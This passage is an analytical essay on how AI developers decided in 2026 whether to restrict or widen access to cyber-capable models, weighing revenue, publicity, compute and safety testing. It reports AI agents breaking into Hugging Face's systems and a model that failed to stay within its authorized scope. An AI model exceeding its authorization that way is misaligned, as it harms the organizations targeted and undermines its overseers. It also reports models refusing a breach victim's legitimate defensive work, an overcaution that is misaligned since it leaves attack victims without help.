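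Every developer has a financial reason to widen access to its models. Fable 5 cost customers twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, though Penn argued that it could still be cheaper per task. A restricted phase therefore meant withholding Anthropic's most expensive product from most of its customers. Fable 5, the version with the larger market, had a launch date, but Penn gave no timeline for wider access to Mythos 5, the unlocked version.

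Restricted access can also earn money. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI considers defensive cybersecurity sales a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new chief revenue officer. These sales weaken the pressure to open an unlocked version to everyone, since the customers who will pay most for it are already eligible, but they add pressure to admit more of those customers.

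Customers push against safeguards as well as restrictions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but the models refused, Forlini reported. Hugging Face said it was forced to use an open Chinese model instead. A developer that loosens its safeguards because of this is responding to a customer but also to a real safety problem, since the refusals hurt a victim during an attack.

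A competitor's release gives a developer two reasons to open its own model. The developer is losing customers, and keeping its model closed prevents less harm because attackers can use the competitor's. GPT-5.5 was on sale within about three weeks of the Mythos announcement, but its safeguards meant that it gave attackers much less than an open-weight equivalent would have. When Anthropic opened Fable 5, Kimi K3 was still more than a month away, so Anthropic could not have justified the release by saying that attackers already had the same capabilities without safeguards.

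### Marketing and rationing

Critics have suspected since GPT-2 that companies withhold models partly for publicity. Oren Etzioni questioned the fanfare in 2019, and Simon Willison raised a milder version of this concern about Mythos Preview. The 2026 launches partly fit this suspicion. Google published record test scores for Argon two weeks before most people could check them. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber with the news that it had helped find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, which both showed why the model was dangerous and advertised its skill.

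The companies reply that the danger is real and that they don't want the delay. Anthropic wrote in June that it was working as quickly as it could to release Mythos-level abilities safely, and Google said that a model as capable as Argon required a phased release. Tests support the claim of danger. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, the strongest model Anthropic was then selling to the public. AISI, which has no product to sell, also ranked the Mythos models ahead of every public model it had tested. But an accurate warning can also be good advertising, so these results don't show how much publicity influenced the decision to restrict access.

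The other suspicion is that developers restrict models because they lack the computers to run them for everyone. Anthropic's conduct gives this some support. It told users of Mythos Preview that Mythos 5 would cost them substantially less, and it opened Fable 5 to subscribers in stages because it expected high and unpredictable demand. A company with a costly model and limited computing capacity would have reason to delay wide release until it had a cheaper model, and to say it was delaying out of caution.

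A shortage of computing capacity explains Argon's restriction less well. Google launched the model at $2 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and $10 per million output tokens, and both prices were due to double after November 30, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A company short of computers would be unlikely to charge half price for seven weeks to attract more use. Google may still have excluded free users because of the cost of serving them.

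Neither a computing shortage nor publicity explains the restrictions on the unlocked versions well. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so their answers need about the same amount of computing. If Anthropic had only been short of computing, it could have sold a limited amount of Mythos 5 to anyone at a high price, but it checked who the customers were instead.

### Releases that developers stopped

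The strongest evidence that commercial pressure is not the whole explanation is OpenAI's reported decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October 2026. Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's report of the decision on September 28. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

OpenAI gave up a planned release of its main product line while Anthropic and Google were both launching models. The loss was limited because OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it still had a new flagship to sell. By December, AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Businesses also don't want an agent that goes beyond its instructions, and after the Hugging Face breach, another incident could have hurt OpenAI more than a delay. Its commercial interests and its safety concerns therefore probably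 both favored giving up the release.

GPT-6 Astra came out weeks late because OpenAI had paused its work after the breach and then took extra time on safeguards. OpenAI said it would extend Astra's advanced cyber functions once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". This is at least a stated condition, but outsiders cannot check whether it has been met.

GPT-6 Cyber is weaker counter-evidence because restricting it cost OpenAI little in sales. OpenAI planned to admit every approved Daybreak Red customer within weeks, and security teams in that tier were the model's main market.

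In September, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks, and accepted that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless work. Fable 5.1 had fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 did at launch, but its safeguards still intervened more readily than those on Opus 5. Anthropic would have loosened Fable 5.1's safeguards further if it had been responding only to complaints.

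OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because a test had found a fault, but Anthropic released Fable 5 before AISI had finished its test. These cases suggest that developers are more willing to delay a model when they have evidence of a problem than when they lack evidence that it is safe. Two decisions are too few to establish this, but if it is right, developers will tend to open a model before anyone has time to find its rarer faults.

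### Telling pressure from evidence

The reason a company gives for opening access to a model is very little help in telling whether safety evidence or commercial pressure decided it. Suppose developers credit better safeguards in 95% of openings decided by evidence and 90% of those decided by pressure. That explanation then multiplies the odds that evidence decided by only 95/90, or about 1.06. A useful sign is much more common in one case than in the other. If developers wait for an outside test to finish in 60% of evidence-led openings and 20% of pressure-led ones, seeing them wait triples the odds. All these percentages are invented to illustrate the method.

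| Sign | If evidence decided | If pressure decided | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer credits better safeguards | Expected | Expected | Fable 5 and Argon |
| Outside testers finish first | Expected | Less likely | CAISI tested Sol before release, but AISI had not finished with Fable 5 |
| The same attack does worse after the restricted phase than before it | Expected | Possible | Partly shown for Sol |
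| A failed test stops a release | Expected | Less likely | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| The opening follows a rival's launch | By coincidence, or because attackers now have an equivalent | Expected | Argon followed new models from OpenAI and Anthropic |

Testing the same attack before and after the restricted period would be the most informative comparison, because it measures what the developer achieved while the model was closed. OpenAI's strongest attack on Sol stopped working after the company improved the safeguards, though the improvement may have come before the preview began. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with older Opus models, which shows that its safeguards were better than the previous public ones but not how much they had improved since April.

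It would also help if developers published when each safety test began and ended, its result, and when managers chose the launch day. If managers chose the day first and fitted the tests around it, readers could ask what result would have changed the date. Companies often have to arrange prices, advertising contracts and customer announcements in advance, so they could produce most of this record from their own calendars.
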